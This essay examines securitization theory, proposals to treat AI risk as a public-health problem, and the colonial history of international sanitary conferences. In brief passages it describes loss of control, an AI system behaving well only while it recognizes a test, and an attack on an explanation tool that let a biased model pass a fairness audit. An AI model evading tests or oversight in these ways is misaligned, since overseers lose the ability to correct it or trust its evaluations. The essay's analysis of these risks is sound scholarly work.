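# Public-health framings of AI risk and the securitization of global health

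## What securitization means and why AI risk is compared with disease

In international relations, securitization means presenting an issue as an existential threat so that an audience accepts measures outside normal political rules. Scholars have applied the concept to migration, climate change, energy and disease. Many who work on global health argue that over the past few decades governments and international bodies turned health into a security issue, which led to measures such as emergency powers, secrecy and national stockpiles.

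Some researchers and public figures propose treating the dangers of artificial intelligence as a public health problem, partly to keep them away from the military and the politics of emergency. They are proposing a framing, which is a way of describing a problem that suggests its cause, who is responsible and what kind of remedy fits. For example, calling overdose deaths a crime problem suggests policing, while calling them a health problem suggests treatment. But if health already has an emergency politics of its own, governments that describe AI risk as a health problem may bring it into emergency politics instead of keeping it out.

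### The parts of a securitizing move

Most scholars start from *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) traces their approach, usually called the Copenhagen School, to the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute and to 1990s debates about what "security" means. The Copenhagen School asked how something comes to count as a security problem, whereas earlier scholars mostly took threats as given and asked how states should meet them.

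In securitization theory, a *securitizing actor*, typically a head of government or a senior official, makes a *claim of existential threat* that a *referent object* will perish unless somebody deals with the danger before everything else. The referent object is classically the state, though it can also be a nation's identity or the human species. The actor addresses the claim to an *audience*, such as a parliament or a group of allied governments, and needs its agreement. If the audience agrees, the actor gains room for *exceptional measures*. *The oversecuritization of global health* (Wenham, 2019) quotes the 1998 book's description of these as "emergency measures beyond the rules that would otherwise bind".

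A leader can securitize a real danger or an invented one, and a disease can kill many people without anyone securitizing it. Until the audience agrees, the leader has made only a securitizing move, which may fail.

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the United Nations agency for health, and nearly every country belongs to it. Its secretariat in Geneva, led by a Director-General, tracks outbreaks and advises governments but cannot force them to follow its advice. Its influence comes from its expertise and central position. The Director-General can also raise a formal global alarm under the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on how states report and respond to events that may spread disease across borders.

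She did so for the first time in 2009, over H1N1 influenza (swine flu). Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen (2014) treat the episode as a case of securitization in *WHO decides on the exception?*. The Director-General was the actor, the world's population the referent object, a global pandemic the threat, and the member states the main audience. With the help of a secret Emergency Committee, she issued alerts and recommendations that pressed states to buy large amounts of vaccine, and many did. The outbreak proved fairly mild. Journalists and European parliamentarians attacked the lack of transparency, and some critics alleged that companies had captured the decision.

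Rule-breaking fits less well than the other parts, because a government that buys vaccine breaks no rule. The 2009 response was exceptional because one official, advised in secret, defined the emergency for everybody else.

The referent object also changes from one disease to the next. Wenham shows that with HIV the worry was about the stability of states and about armies, some of which in Africa had infection rates as high as 50 per cent. With influenza it was about the global population, especially in the West, and about trade and travel. With Zika in 2015–16 it was about newborn children and the coming Olympic Games in Brazil. If the army is the referent object, soldiers have a claim to treatment ahead of civilians, one of the drawbacks Stefan Elbe identified in the securitization of HIV.

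### Wæver's case for less security

Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) describes "security" as a speech act, an utterance that does something in being said, as a promise does. By calling an issue a matter of security, a representative of the state claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary. Because elites make this claim, they can use it to take control of an issue, including for their own purposes. Wæver therefore distrusted securitization, and his slogan was "less security, more politics!" He preferred desecuritization, which moves an issue from emergency handling back into ordinary political debate and procedure.

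The slogan came out of Cold War Europe. Communist governments treated much ordinary contact with the West as a threat to the state's survival, which gave them a pretext to suppress it. Western supporters of détente tried to remove that pretext by reassuring the regimes, hoping that more matters would then be treated as open to negotiation rather than as questions of survival. Wæver credits détente with softening the Eastern regimes but does not claim that it brought them down in 1989.

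Wæver's discussion of the environment comes closer to AI. Around 1990, many people wanted to call environmental damage a security issue because the label attracts attention and money. Wæver gathered the objections. Environmental harm is mostly unintended, while security thinking grew out of contests between opposing wills. Security thinking also favors centralized state responses, which suit invasions better than pollution, and encourages people to look for the culprit abroad and overlook their own contribution. Buzan suggested treating the environment as an economic matter instead, so that producers and tax officials would count the costs of environmental damage and the state would not need emergency powers.

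The present proposal about AI is more or less the same, with public health in place of economics. The substitution is less harmless than it looks, because public health now has an emergency apparatus.

Wæver's preference has its critics. Elbe's study of HIV also found benefits, since security language raised awareness and made governments commit more resources. Rita Floyd, in *When is securitization morally required*, goes further, arguing that securitization becomes a duty once less harmful measures have failed to deal with a threat, and is permissible even earlier if it has the best chance of success. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen would leave the description of the threat alone and put legal checks, such as judicial review and a duty of transparency, on the powers that come with it. They reason that going from "this endangers us all" to "so the rules do not apply" is a political step that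 nobody has to take and that opponents can contest.

### Governing a risk instead of defeating a threat

Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, distinguishes riskification from both emergency and everyday politics. Riskification presents an issue as a risk that calls for long-term precaution, while securitization presents it as a threat that somebody must defeat. A threat does harm directly, whereas a risk lies in the conditions that make harm possible, so the remedy is to manage those conditions. For example, an aircraft landing with infected passengers is a threat, while crowded farms and understaffed hospitals create a risk. A government can stop the aircraft, but it has to keep managing conditions on the farms.

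Corry developed this idea by rereading studies that had described climate change as a securitized issue. Much of everyday public health also fits his description, because food inspection and clean water are precautions without an enemy or an end date. People who propose a health framing for AI may be hoping for this kind of precaution.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that precaution can spread security measures further than anyone wanted, because almost anything may help make some future catastrophe possible. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention could make it easy to devastate civilization. They argue that treating this idea as a serious security problem leads to surveillance of the whole planet and policing of people before they act. A framing without enemies or states of emergency could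 therefore still lead to permanent monitoring.

### When the words and the measures come apart

The main doubt about securitization theory is that it links describing an issue as a security threat to taking emergency measures, but in practice each occurs without the other.

Exceptional measures can be introduced quietly, and an analyst who studied only speeches would miss them. *'Securitization' revisited*, a survey of the field by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, cites Basaran's work on the waiting zones inside airports, which states created through ordinary laws. It also describes Didier Bigo's research on migration, where the treatment of migrants as a danger came partly from administrative routine, such as profiling and risk assessment.

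Conversely, officials can adopt unexceptional policies in the name of security, as Floyd discusses in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures*. By the Copenhagen School's standard, such cases are not successful securitization, but Floyd objects that scholars set this standard themselves. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde conceded in their 1998 book that attempts to securitize the environment mostly led to "politicization only", meaning more attention through normal channels.

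It is also often unclear which audience has to accept that there is a threat. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair won the formal support of Parliament but not the moral support of the British public, and the invasion went ahead.

The concept is still useful despite these objections, but they affect what can serve as evidence. A minister's remark that a disease threatens national security proves little until we know which rules the government then set aside. The fact that a government closed its borders also does not show that security language led it to do so.

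### What people fear from AI, and why they mention pandemics

The AI risks at issue fall roughly into three groups. *Misuse* is a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, for instance by designing a pathogen or breaking into a power company's network. An *accident* is harm that nobody intended, as when a faulty system misreads scans across a chain of hospitals. *Loss of control* means that capable AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people can no longer correct or stop the systems.

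Wæver's point about opposing wills separates these cases. The language of threat and defense fits misuse fairly well because there is an adversary. Accidents resemble pollution or infection, since nobody intends them. Loss of control is hard to classify because it can be described as a struggle with a system that pursues its own aims, which favors defense, or as a very large engineering failure, which favors prevention.

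Disease is an attractive comparison because outbreaks cross borders, they usually cause harm that nobody intended, and early warning helps a great deal. Health also has institutions built for such problems, some more than a century old, while most institutions that govern AI are only a few years old.

The best-known use of the comparison is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Several hundred AI researchers, executives and others signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Sam Altman.

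That sentence contains most parts of a securitizing move. The signatories are the actor, and their expertise gives the claim weight. The referent object is humanity, and "extinction" is literally an existential threat. But the signatories ask only for priority and propose no exceptional measure, so a mild reading is possible, and it has a precedent. Trombetta, whose work is also discussed in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, found that people who spoke of environmental security often wanted the issue higher on the agenda and had no interest in emergency powers.

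The examples in the sentence, however, bring AI closer to security politics. The sentence compares AI with pandemics, the area of health with the most developed emergency systems, and lists them next to nuclear war. It could instead have mentioned smoking, or tuberculosis, which kills over a million people in a typical year.

Humanity is also an unusual referent object because no institution represents it as a whole. In the same month, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met the heads of AI companies to discuss existential risk, and Hobson and Corry ask who gets to act for the species at such meetings. States or experts must claim to do so, and powerful ones may present their own interests as everyone's.

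### Two explanations of the slide

Suppose that health did slide into emergency politics. There are two rival hypotheses about why.

The first hypothesis is that **the framing causes the slide**. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen give its most precise version, which they call the "emergency trap". In 2003 WHO exceeded its normal authority in responding to SARS, a new and deadly respiratory disease. The response succeeded, and emergency powers became a lasting part of the organization. Those powers made it easier to declare the next emergency, in 2009, and gave WHO more reason to do so. The sequence fits the hypothesis, but it covers one organization and two outbreaks. COVID-19 offers broader but looser support. Kirk and McDonald (2021), in *The Politics of Exceptionalism*, observe that governments that spoke of being "at war" with the virus frequently linked the phrase to wider police powers and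 national lockdowns. That connection could run in either direction, because a leader who has already decided on a lockdown has good reason to talk about war.

The second hypothesis is that **scarcity, sovereignty and fear cause the slide whatever the framing**. Governments keep scarce vaccine for themselves and guard their control over borders and information, and frightened voters demand visible action. The older version of WHO's health regulations provides some evidence for this. It covered only a few diseases, such as cholera, plague and yellow fever, and states often failed to report even those because they feared for their prestige and trade. Curley and Herington's comparison of avian influenza in Vietnam and Indonesia also suggests that the structure of the state matters as well as the framing. Leaders in both countries presented the disease as a security threat, but Vietnam's central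 government met little resistance, while Indonesia's decentralized administration kept frustrating leaders in Jakarta.

If the framing causes governments to hoard and conceal, a health problem that nobody describes as a threat should stay within ordinary procedure even when supplies run short. If pressure is the cause, governments should hoard and conceal whenever it is high enough, including in periods when no one spoke of health security. For AI, the first hypothesis would make the choice of words important and would count against using pandemics as the model. Under the second, that choice would matter much less than the rules on disclosure, sharing and emergency powers that governments agree before a crisis. Both hypotheses could be partly true, since fear makes talk of threats persuasive and such talk adds to the fear. The most informative cases are therefore those in which governments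 were afraid but did not talk of threats, or talked of threats without being afraid.

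## Proposals to treat AI risk as a public health problem

Whether a health framing would keep AI out of emergency politics depends partly on which parts of public health the proposals adopt. Some writers adopt its ethics and its practice of harm reduction, as in needle exchanges, and others its methods for counting cases, as in lung cancer statistics. A third group wants to copy its preparations for emergencies, such as pandemic plans, and a fourth its global institutions, such as the World Health Organization. These writers seldom state that they aim to keep AI away from the military.

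### Harm reduction and public health ethics

*AI Governance* (Wagner, Doerr and Schmit, 2024) starts from the claim that AI is becoming a *structural determinant of health*. Determinants of health are conditions such as income, housing and discrimination that affect who falls ill, and AI now influences many of them. For example, software that selects loan applicants can widen gaps in home ownership. Wagner, Doerr and Schmit mention warnings of extinction only in passing because they expect AI to do great damage well short of that, mainly by deepening inequalities.

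The concept Wagner, Doerr and Schmit develop furthest is harm reduction, the principle that a workable measure can be better than an ideal one that nobody can carry out. Needle exchanges, the standard example, prevent infections without ending drug use. For AI, the ideal measure would be binding law, but it faces the "pacing problem", meaning that technology changes faster than legislatures do. A statute that defines AI by the systems of the day soon goes out of date, and one that defines it broadly leaves companies unable to tell what is forbidden. They therefore recommend starting with soft law, meaning standards that are often voluntary and quick to revise.

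They admit that soft law is weakly enforced and suggest two remedies. Regulators could be more lenient with companies that meet a recognized standard, much as American regulators rely on the accreditation standards of the Joint Commission, a private body, when they oversee hospitals. Developers could also write ethical standards into the licenses for AI systems, and a quasi-governmental regulator could pool the separate rights to enforce those terms.

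The hospital example is weaker than the paper claims. Accreditation matters to a hospital because the state can take away its license, and most AI developers have nothing comparable to lose. Legislatures also do not always lag. In 2025, California passed a law on companion chatbots that lets users sue over violations (Healthbeat, 2026), although it is too early to know whether the law works. Harm reduction also gives no rule for when to end a second-best measure, so a government could cite voluntary standards for years as a reason to put off a law.

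The other three concepts concern what to weigh. Research on *social determinants of health* can show how much damage racial bias does, which helps a hospital weigh a staffing tool's bias against the time it saves. *Public health ethics* deals with conflicts between individuals and populations. Medical ethics relies on each patient's consent, which is a poor fit for data about millions of people. WHO's 2017 guidance on disease surveillance instead balances the common good, equity, respect for persons and good governance. *One Health* is the idea that the health of people, animals and the environment is interdependent. It implies that rules written separately for medicine and farming could obstruct work on drug-resistant infections, which needs data from both.

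One paper criticizes the Biden administration's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* for recognizing individual and community interests without explaining what to do when they conflict, but the paper's own four principles do not settle such conflicts either. Its more modest complaint, that AI guidelines neglect public health, is easier to accept. A review of 638 soft-law frameworks for AI identified 78 themes, of which five concerned health and none concerned public health.

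### Counting AI incidents as health agencies count cases

The AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mostly from news reports, held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025. If reports of a harm double, the systems may have become more dangerous, more people may be using them, or journalists may be paying more attention. Health agencies face the same difficulty during an outbreak, because wider testing finds more infections. During COVID-19, many agencies divided the epidemic into phases and matched measures to each phase without waiting for exact counts.

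Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, propose six phases for each type of AI incident:

1. *No evidenced occurrence*: nobody has recorded an incident, perhaps because nobody looked.
2. *Rare occurrence*: incidents appear now and then, at a very low rate relative to use.
3. *Rapid expansion and unmitigated*: incidents grow faster than use of the technology, and no effective controls exist.
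4. *Endemic and unmitigated*: the rate settles at a high level and the harm becomes routine.
5. *Endemic and mitigated*: incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
6. *Rare and mitigated*: incidents are few and mild, which is a plausible long-term goal.

Governments would respond differently to each phase, from simply watching for early signs to mandatory reporting and audits.

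Abraham and colleagues checked the method on self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. They assigned a phase to each month from January 2019 to February 2025 twice, first from the database and then from the state's records. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two sets of phases matched in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance, so the count based on news coverage contained almost no information about the true phase. The number of incidents in the database stayed flat while the number per million miles appeared to fall, although the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

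Abraham and colleagues conclude that panels of experts should declare the phases, using the statistics as one input. To illustrate, they read the incident reports and identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in October 2023. This is a weak test of expert judgment because the researchers read the reports themselves, in a study that also analyzed the state's figures, and assumed that companies rarely let their cars become less safe, which a regulator would want to check.

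Their other case, deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people), has no official record to check against. In place of mileage, they used the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. After adjusting for this and for public attention, they found that the risk rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw numbers surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data. Their six-phase rules would have classified deepfakes as "endemic and mitigated", but they chose "endemic and unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any intervention reduced the risk in a lasting way. The choice is defensible, and it means that the label depended more on judgment than on the model.

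### Acting before anyone knows the mechanism

Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, compares people who govern AI to epidemiologists who identified causes of disease before anyone understood the mechanisms. In the 1850s, the London physician John Snow traced cholera to contaminated water without knowing which organism caused it. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill linked smoking to lung cancer from 1950 onward, finding a risk 9 to 30 times higher among smokers, and the US Surgeon General's report followed in 1964. Scientists worked out the molecular mechanism only decades later. Similarly, researchers cannot reliably explain a large model's answers from its internal computations, and the tools for explaining them can mislead. In one experiment, an attack on such a tool cut the apparent importance of race by 90 percent, which let a biased model pass a fairness audit.

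Tempest-Walters proposes studying what AI systems recommend and how professionals respond. For each exchange, software would record the task, the recommendation, the stated reasons, how serious an error would be, how well the recommendation fits policy, how well the evidence supports the reasons, whether the professional overrode the recommendation, and what they chose instead. A bank might discover that its system gives poorly supported advice whenever an applicant has a past bankruptcy, and could step in without knowing why the model does so.

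Doll and Hill had two advantages that this proposal lacks. They studied deaths, which are hard to miscount, and their measurements did not depend on cigarettes. In this proposal, one AI model scores another, so the measuring instrument is the same kind of thing as what it measures. Tempest-Walters calls this the main disanalogy with epidemiology and tries to limit it by using a scoring model from a different model family.

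A small demonstration used 19 fictional rheumatology patients, with treatment plans from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists. The judging model scored every plan twice, giving the same policy score in 84 percent of cases and the same evidence score in 81 percent. On evidence, it rated GPT-4 above the specialists and GPT-3.5 level with them, apparently because the specialists gave brief reasons and used some treatments whose support lay outside the guideline the model was given. The scores were repeatable but could still be consistently wrong. Tempest-Walters argues that reliable measurement has to come first, because researchers could dependably link cholesterol to heart disease only after more than 500 laboratories had adopted a common reference method. That is a good reason to develop the scoring method, but nobody has yet linked its scores to patient outcomes.

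Both epidemiological proposals also need data on many similar events. Car collisions and banks' rejections of applicants are frequent enough to count, but nobody can estimate the rate of a catastrophe that has not happened. Abraham and colleagues suggest that serious incidents may have milder precursors, and that responding quickly to those would also reduce the chance of disaster. If so, counting small incidents would help with large ones, but their two case studies do not test this idea.

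### A White House office for AI emergencies

Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, drew on emergency planning rather than epidemiology in *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review. The article responded to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, which told federal agencies to test AI models for dangerous capabilities. Wasil asked what the government would do if a test found that a model could help develop weapons of mass destruction, or that models would soon escape human control. He expected a rushed reaction because nobody had planned a response.

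Wasil's proposal is modeled on the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which Congress passed after COVID-19 and which created the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. He lists features of the office that an AI equivalent could copy. The office has to make sure that the government as a whole can prepare for pandemics and other biological threats, and Wasil thinks similar wording for AI would catch threats that no agency now covers. The office also clarifies which agency does what, advises on international cooperation, runs drills and serves as "principal advisor to the President" on pandemics. In one AI drill Wasil imagines, a whistleblower reveals a technique that lets an AI model already on the market design a new biological weapon, and the government has little time before the knowledge spreads. In another, an AI system begins to automate AI research and quickly produces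 powerful systems that existing safeguards cannot contain.

The case for an office of this kind is fairly strong, since a government that tests for danger also needs a plan for what to do if it finds any. The essay leaves open which powers the President would use after receiving the advice. A drill can rehearse a voluntary recall or a forced shutdown of private companies, which require very different preparation.

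### Global institutions and the medical profession

In the TIME opinion article *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that the world has governed global risks before, citing nuclear weapons and infectious diseases, and can do so again. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland and UN human rights chief, and Ahmet Üzümcü once led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Nuclear agreements limit who may have certain materials and provide for inspections, whereas the International Health Regulations mostly ask states to report outbreaks, and WHO cannot make them comply.

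Much of what Robinson has since proposed resembles arms control more than disease control. In a November 2026 interview published by Infobae, *Mary Robinson reclama una gobernanza internacional de la IA*, she called for safety tests, rules on autonomous weapons and governance tied to the United Nations. She also said there is no exact model to copy, which is a fair answer to the objection that AI is not a virus. She expects middle-sized countries to start a treaty and draw in the great powers later. She also wanted AI development paused that month, according to The Journal's *Mary Robinson says AI has 'gone far enough'*.

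Robinson's position originated with The Elders, the group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded in 2007, which called for an international AI safety body in May 2023. The Elders later published a statement that gives the UN "an essential role". Its signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former Director-General of WHO.

The WHO's current finances make it a less encouraging precedent for an AI body than it may seem. Think Global Health reports that it has a $2.5 billion shortfall and has lost American funding, which once made up a fifth of its resources. Yet 124 countries have approved a new Pandemic Agreement for the WHO to carry out. An AI body modeled on the WHO could have many members and little money.

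Medical authors in BJGP Life, a publication for British general practitioners, describe artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of thinking, as an enormous threat to public health. They urge doctors to use their credibility to press for safeguards and regulation. In October 2026, a commission convened by *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, went further. It named 17 threats to health this century and gave only nuclear war and the malicious use of AI "extinction potential", though it judged both unlikely, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. The commission counted loss of control as a form of malicious use, even though it can happen without anyone intending it, which puts an engineering failure in the category that most invites talk of enemies.

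The rest of the list is much more ordinary, including smoking, obesity, air pollution and poor schooling. UNN's *AI and nuclear conflict named as threats to human extinction by 2100* explains that the commission modeled how many years of healthy life each threat could take away and kept only those with possible solutions. Ibrahim Abubakar, a member of the commission, said the aim was to show policymakers what they can realistically change, not to scare them. The editorial accompanying the report nevertheless used the phrase "apocalypse on humanity".

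### Objections to the comparison

An infectious disease has a causal agent that a laboratory can identify, but AI harms do not. Wasil concedes that pandemic threats all involve biological agents, while AI threats range from terrorists to rogue systems. He adds that scientists understand AI threats less well and that the most worrying systems do not exist yet, but he argues that coordination, tested plans and fast decisions are useful in either case. That seems right for a coordinating office, but it is not enough for epidemiology, because analysts have to know what counts as a case. Abraham and colleagues handle this by tracking each type of incident separately, as health agencies do with measles and influenza.

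Adaptation is harder to deal with. Bacteria become resistant to drugs, but not by studying the rules meant to control them. If a platform bans a fraudster's tool, the fraudster can switch to another within the hour, and an AI system that recognized a test could behave well only while it lasted. A low count might then mean that the controls work or that the system has learned to avoid them. Tempest-Walters's proposal has a milder version of this problem, since professionals who see a low score will probably override the AI more often, whatever the quality of its advice. The proposed remedy is to judge the scores by later outcomes, such as patients' health, instead of by overrides, but those outcomes come too late if a harm is irreversible the first time it happens.

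By comparison, the missing denominator looks like a practical problem. Governments could require companies to disclose how much people use their systems, and Abraham and colleagues want mandatory incident reports as well. California's mileage rule shows this is possible. But a mile is an unusually good unit, and chatbots have no obvious equivalent, because one conversation may be a request for a recipe and another a suicidal user's plea for help.

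Medical language may also conceal who is responsible. Calling deepfake fraud "endemic" makes it sound like a property of the population, when particular people commit the fraud, write the tools and run the platforms. The case studies by Abraham and colleagues illustrate the problem. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber halted its self-driving operations at once, because regulators knew which company to contact. By contrast, programmers had copied deepfake tools thousands of times before any authority took an interest. The researchers found that a marked fall in risk followed a TikTok policy of August 2020, while the EU's AI Act and the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement by governments on AI safety, brought no visible benefit. The TikTok result is weak evidence, since recorded incidents were close to zero in 2020 anyway, but it does direct attention to companies.

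Wagner, Doerr and Schmit could rightly answer that public health can identify companies as sources of harm. The study of social determinants traces illness to institutions, and Doll and Hill's research implicated a commercial product, cigarettes. The problem with the soft-law version is that voluntary standards tend to give the companies they cover a large say in the rules, which is one reason The Elders reject self-regulation by the AI industry.

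The objection about democracy applies most directly to the proposed expert panels. A panel that declares a harm to be in "rapid expansion" would in effect be telling governments to act, and a secret committee of experts advising WHO drew heavy criticism for that kind of influence in the 2009 influenza pandemic. Abraham and colleagues know how much authority such statements acquire. Four days after an informal post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", *The Guardian* ran a story that described the post as a study. They propose more careful declarations, backed by models, data and specialists. But better evidence does not settle who appoints the panel, whether it publishes its disagreements, or whether a legislature can overrule it, and those rules would matter more than the statistics.

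### How close each proposal stands to security politics

Harm reduction is the proposal furthest from securitization. Wagner, Doerr and Schmit describe no enemy or emergency, and their first step is a voluntary standard. If their approach fails, it will probably be because companies ignore it.

The epidemiological approach comes closest to Corry's riskification, and it risks the permanent monitoring that Hobson and Corry warned about. Tempest-Walters proposes recording every exchange between a professional and an AI system, which would also create a record of the professional, including each time a doctor or loan officer disagreed with the system. Abraham and colleagues advise agencies to move from "policing everything" to "policing the instability", which would narrow the monitoring if agencies actually stopped policing the rest.

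Wasil's proposal already treats AI risk as a security issue. He writes of foreign adversaries and threats to the homeland, and he wants the adviser close to the President so that the executive can move fast. He does not propose suspending any law, so the plan lacks exceptional measures by the Copenhagen School's definition. But an office built to prepare for emergencies would be the natural one to request such measures, and it would already have practiced doing so.

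Campaigners for global institutions use the language of existential threat more freely than anyone else, which fits a securitizing move, but they mostly recommend ordinary diplomatic measures such as treaties, tests and precaution. A great deal therefore depends on which forum takes up the issue. In September 2026 the UN Security Council did. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, by a former OECD chief of staff, objects that the Council's peace and security mandate left no room for AI's effects on work, inequality and young people's mental health, which are largely the harms Wagner, Doerr and Schmit began with.

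## The International Sanitary Conferences and the colonial origins of health law

Campaigners who want an AI body modeled on the World Health Organization would borrow from rules about a century older than WHO itself. Governments began negotiating those rules in Paris in 1851, at the first of fourteen International Sanitary Conferences, the last of which met in 1938. The phrase "health security" came much later, so it cannot explain any harsh measures in the conferences' treaties. Those treaties therefore help to test whether the security label pushed health into emergency politics.

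The conferences began because of cholera, a bacterial disease that spreads through water contaminated with feces and can kill an untreated person in less than a day. Cholera had long been present in India. It began spreading to other countries in 1817 and reached Europe and North America in the epidemic of 1826–37. Steamships and railways then carried it faster. According to *International health work* (2011), cooperation began as an attempt to reconcile the growing movement of goods and people with the growing risk of infection.

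### Quarantine against free trade

The traditional defense was quarantine, in which port officials held a ship, its passengers and its cargo for a fixed period before anyone could land. Mediterranean ports had developed it against plague, and travelers found the rules expensive and arbitrary. White (2020) notes in *Historical linkages* that quarantine was also an effective way for governments to impose tariffs and fight trade wars under the guise of public health.

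Twelve states, including the Ottoman Empire, each sent a diplomat and a physician to a conference in Paris in 1851. Gavi's *Cholera and the inequitable origins of public health diplomacy* quotes the conference president, who promised "important services to the trade and shipping of the Mediterranean" as well as protection for public health. The delegates agreed on 137 articles after 48 sessions, but their signatures did not bind their governments. *International Sanitary Conferences from the Ottoman perspective (1851–1938)*, by Ersoy, Gungor and Akpinar, reports that only five countries had ratified the text four months later.

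The physicians disagreed about what caused cholera. Contagionists thought people or goods carried it from place to place, so quarantine made sense to them. Anticontagionists blamed local conditions, especially miasma, the bad air they believed rose from filth and decay. If they were right, quarantine was useless and the remedy was to clean up the town.

British and Austrian delegates argued that cholera spread through the atmosphere and affected only people who were poor or already ill, according to *Adrien Proust*, an article on a French physician who later attended the conferences. This theory suited a trading power, because stopping ships would be pointless if the disease were already in the air. Although the British were wrong about how cholera spreads, their remedy was partly right, since clean water does prevent it.

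### Why the first convention took four decades

Scientific uncertainty partly explains the delay. The organizers of the 1859 conference invited only diplomats, to avoid long medical debates, but the conference still produced no lasting agreement. At the 1874 conference in Vienna, delegates welcomed John Snow's work on contaminated water, but most still believed that cholera traveled by air. The German bacteriologist Robert Koch isolated the cholera bacterium in the early 1880s and attended the next European conference, in Rome in 1885.

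British delegates in Rome denied that ships could bring cholera from India to Europe and blocked discussion of its cause. Huber's *Pandemics and the politics of difference* (2020) adds that Britain prevented bacteriological research in India. The governments also disagreed about who should pay, and they brought other quarrels to the talks. France and Germany, which had fought a war in 1870–71, could barely hide their hostility, though both wanted to "force England to reckon with Europe a little more". Britain withdrew from the discussions, and the governments reached no agreement that year.

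The 1892 Venice conference succeeded partly because it attempted less than earlier ones. Its convention covered only cholera, and the delegates concentrated on traffic through the Suez Canal, which had opened in 1869. Bacteriological tests, steam disinfection and medical inspection also let officials clear ships sooner, which shipowners preferred to long detention. *The past and present of pandemic management* records that the Italian delegate, Count d'Arco, wanted a system with "the least possible interference with the freedom of communication and commerce". Later conferences extended the approach. The 1897 Venice conference dealt with plague, after two sailors from Bombay died of it on a ship in London, an event described in *The Third Plague Pandemic in Europe*.

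The resulting bargain was maximum protection against disease with minimum interference with traffic. A government had to tell the others when one of the listed diseases broke out, and the others had to keep their restrictions on its ships and travelers within agreed limits. The two duties depend on each other, because governments are less willing to report outbreaks when they fear losing trade. *Emerging Trends in International Law Concerning Global Infectious Disease Control* calls this arrangement the "classical regime". No international force carried it out, and *An Awkward Fit* explains that this was left to the states themselves.

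### Cholera at Mecca and the Constantinople conference

Muslims who are able must make the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, once in their lives. Mecca lies in the Hejaz, a region of western Arabia that then belonged to the Ottoman Empire. When pilgrims traveled by caravan and sailing boat, an outbreak usually ran its course on the way, so the journey acted as a "natural quarantine" until steamships shortened it.

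In 1865, cholera killed about 15,000 pilgrims according to Huber, while a French report cited by Ersoy and colleagues gives a figure of 30,000 corpses. The disease then spread from the Hejaz to Egypt, and by land and sea to the Mediterranean and the rest of Europe.

France responded by proposing a conference, which opened in Constantinople in February 1866 and lasted until September. Eighteen states took part, including Persia and Egypt. The delegates agreed that cholera had come from India, but Britain had blocked any serious intervention there, and they talked mostly about keeping the disease out of Europe. Ersoy and colleagues describe a plan with several barriers:

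1. Ships from India would stop at a very large quarantine station at Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea.
2. If cholera reached the Hejaz anyway, pilgrims would go to another station on their way home, and could not cross Egypt until they had done so.
3. Further stations would guard the Ottoman border with Persia, and there would be special measures in the Persian Gulf.

The French delegate, Antoine Fauvel, also suggested sending warships to cut off sea traffic from the region. Most of these barriers would stand on Ottoman territory, and Huber writes that the Ottoman Empire and Egypt were largely expected to pay for them. The plan did not stop the ongoing epidemic, which reached the outskirts of Bucharest despite prompt action by the Ottoman government.

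### Pilgrims at al-Tur, passengers at Suez

The best-documented result is the quarantine station at al-Tur, on the Gulf of Suez, which an international board in Egypt opened in 1877 for up to 6,000 pilgrims. Pilgrims had to strip on arrival so that officials could disinfect their clothes and baggage. They received a sterilized shirt and a shower or bath, and doctors separated the sick from the healthy. When there was cholera, a train took everyone to fenced sections under military guard, each with a hundred six-person tents. They stayed at least fifteen days after the last case, so each new case restarted the count.

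Armand Ruffer, the president of the board, thought the arrangements fairly satisfactory because the pilgrims were "so to speak, in our power" and "time is of little object". But he mocked the "gentlemen sitting comfortably in Venice" who ordered the disinfection of thousands of people, and he doubted that anyone could work out scientifically how long to hold them. He concluded that the only safe method was to keep watching the pilgrims after they got home.

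Conditions in the camp were often bad. The physician Justin Karlinski reported in 1891 that the drinking water held more than 2 million germs per cubic centimeter, and an Egyptian traveler found a decaying corpse in a tent. Pilgrims rebelled in 1877, and the Egyptian army put down the rebellion. In 1893, the camp held more than 12,000 people, twice the intended number, with five more ships about to arrive.

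Under the 1892 convention, an ordinary steamship could pass through the Suez Canal "in quarantine" if it had a doctor and a disinfecting stove on board and did not touch shore. Soldiers patrolled the banks, and the ship telegraphed ahead to every port on its route, any of which could refuse it. Ships that needed a check stopped at Moses' Wells, a well-equipped station for fifty passengers. Officials mostly examined the crew and third-class passengers, while first-class passengers could expect to travel without interruption and warships were exempt.

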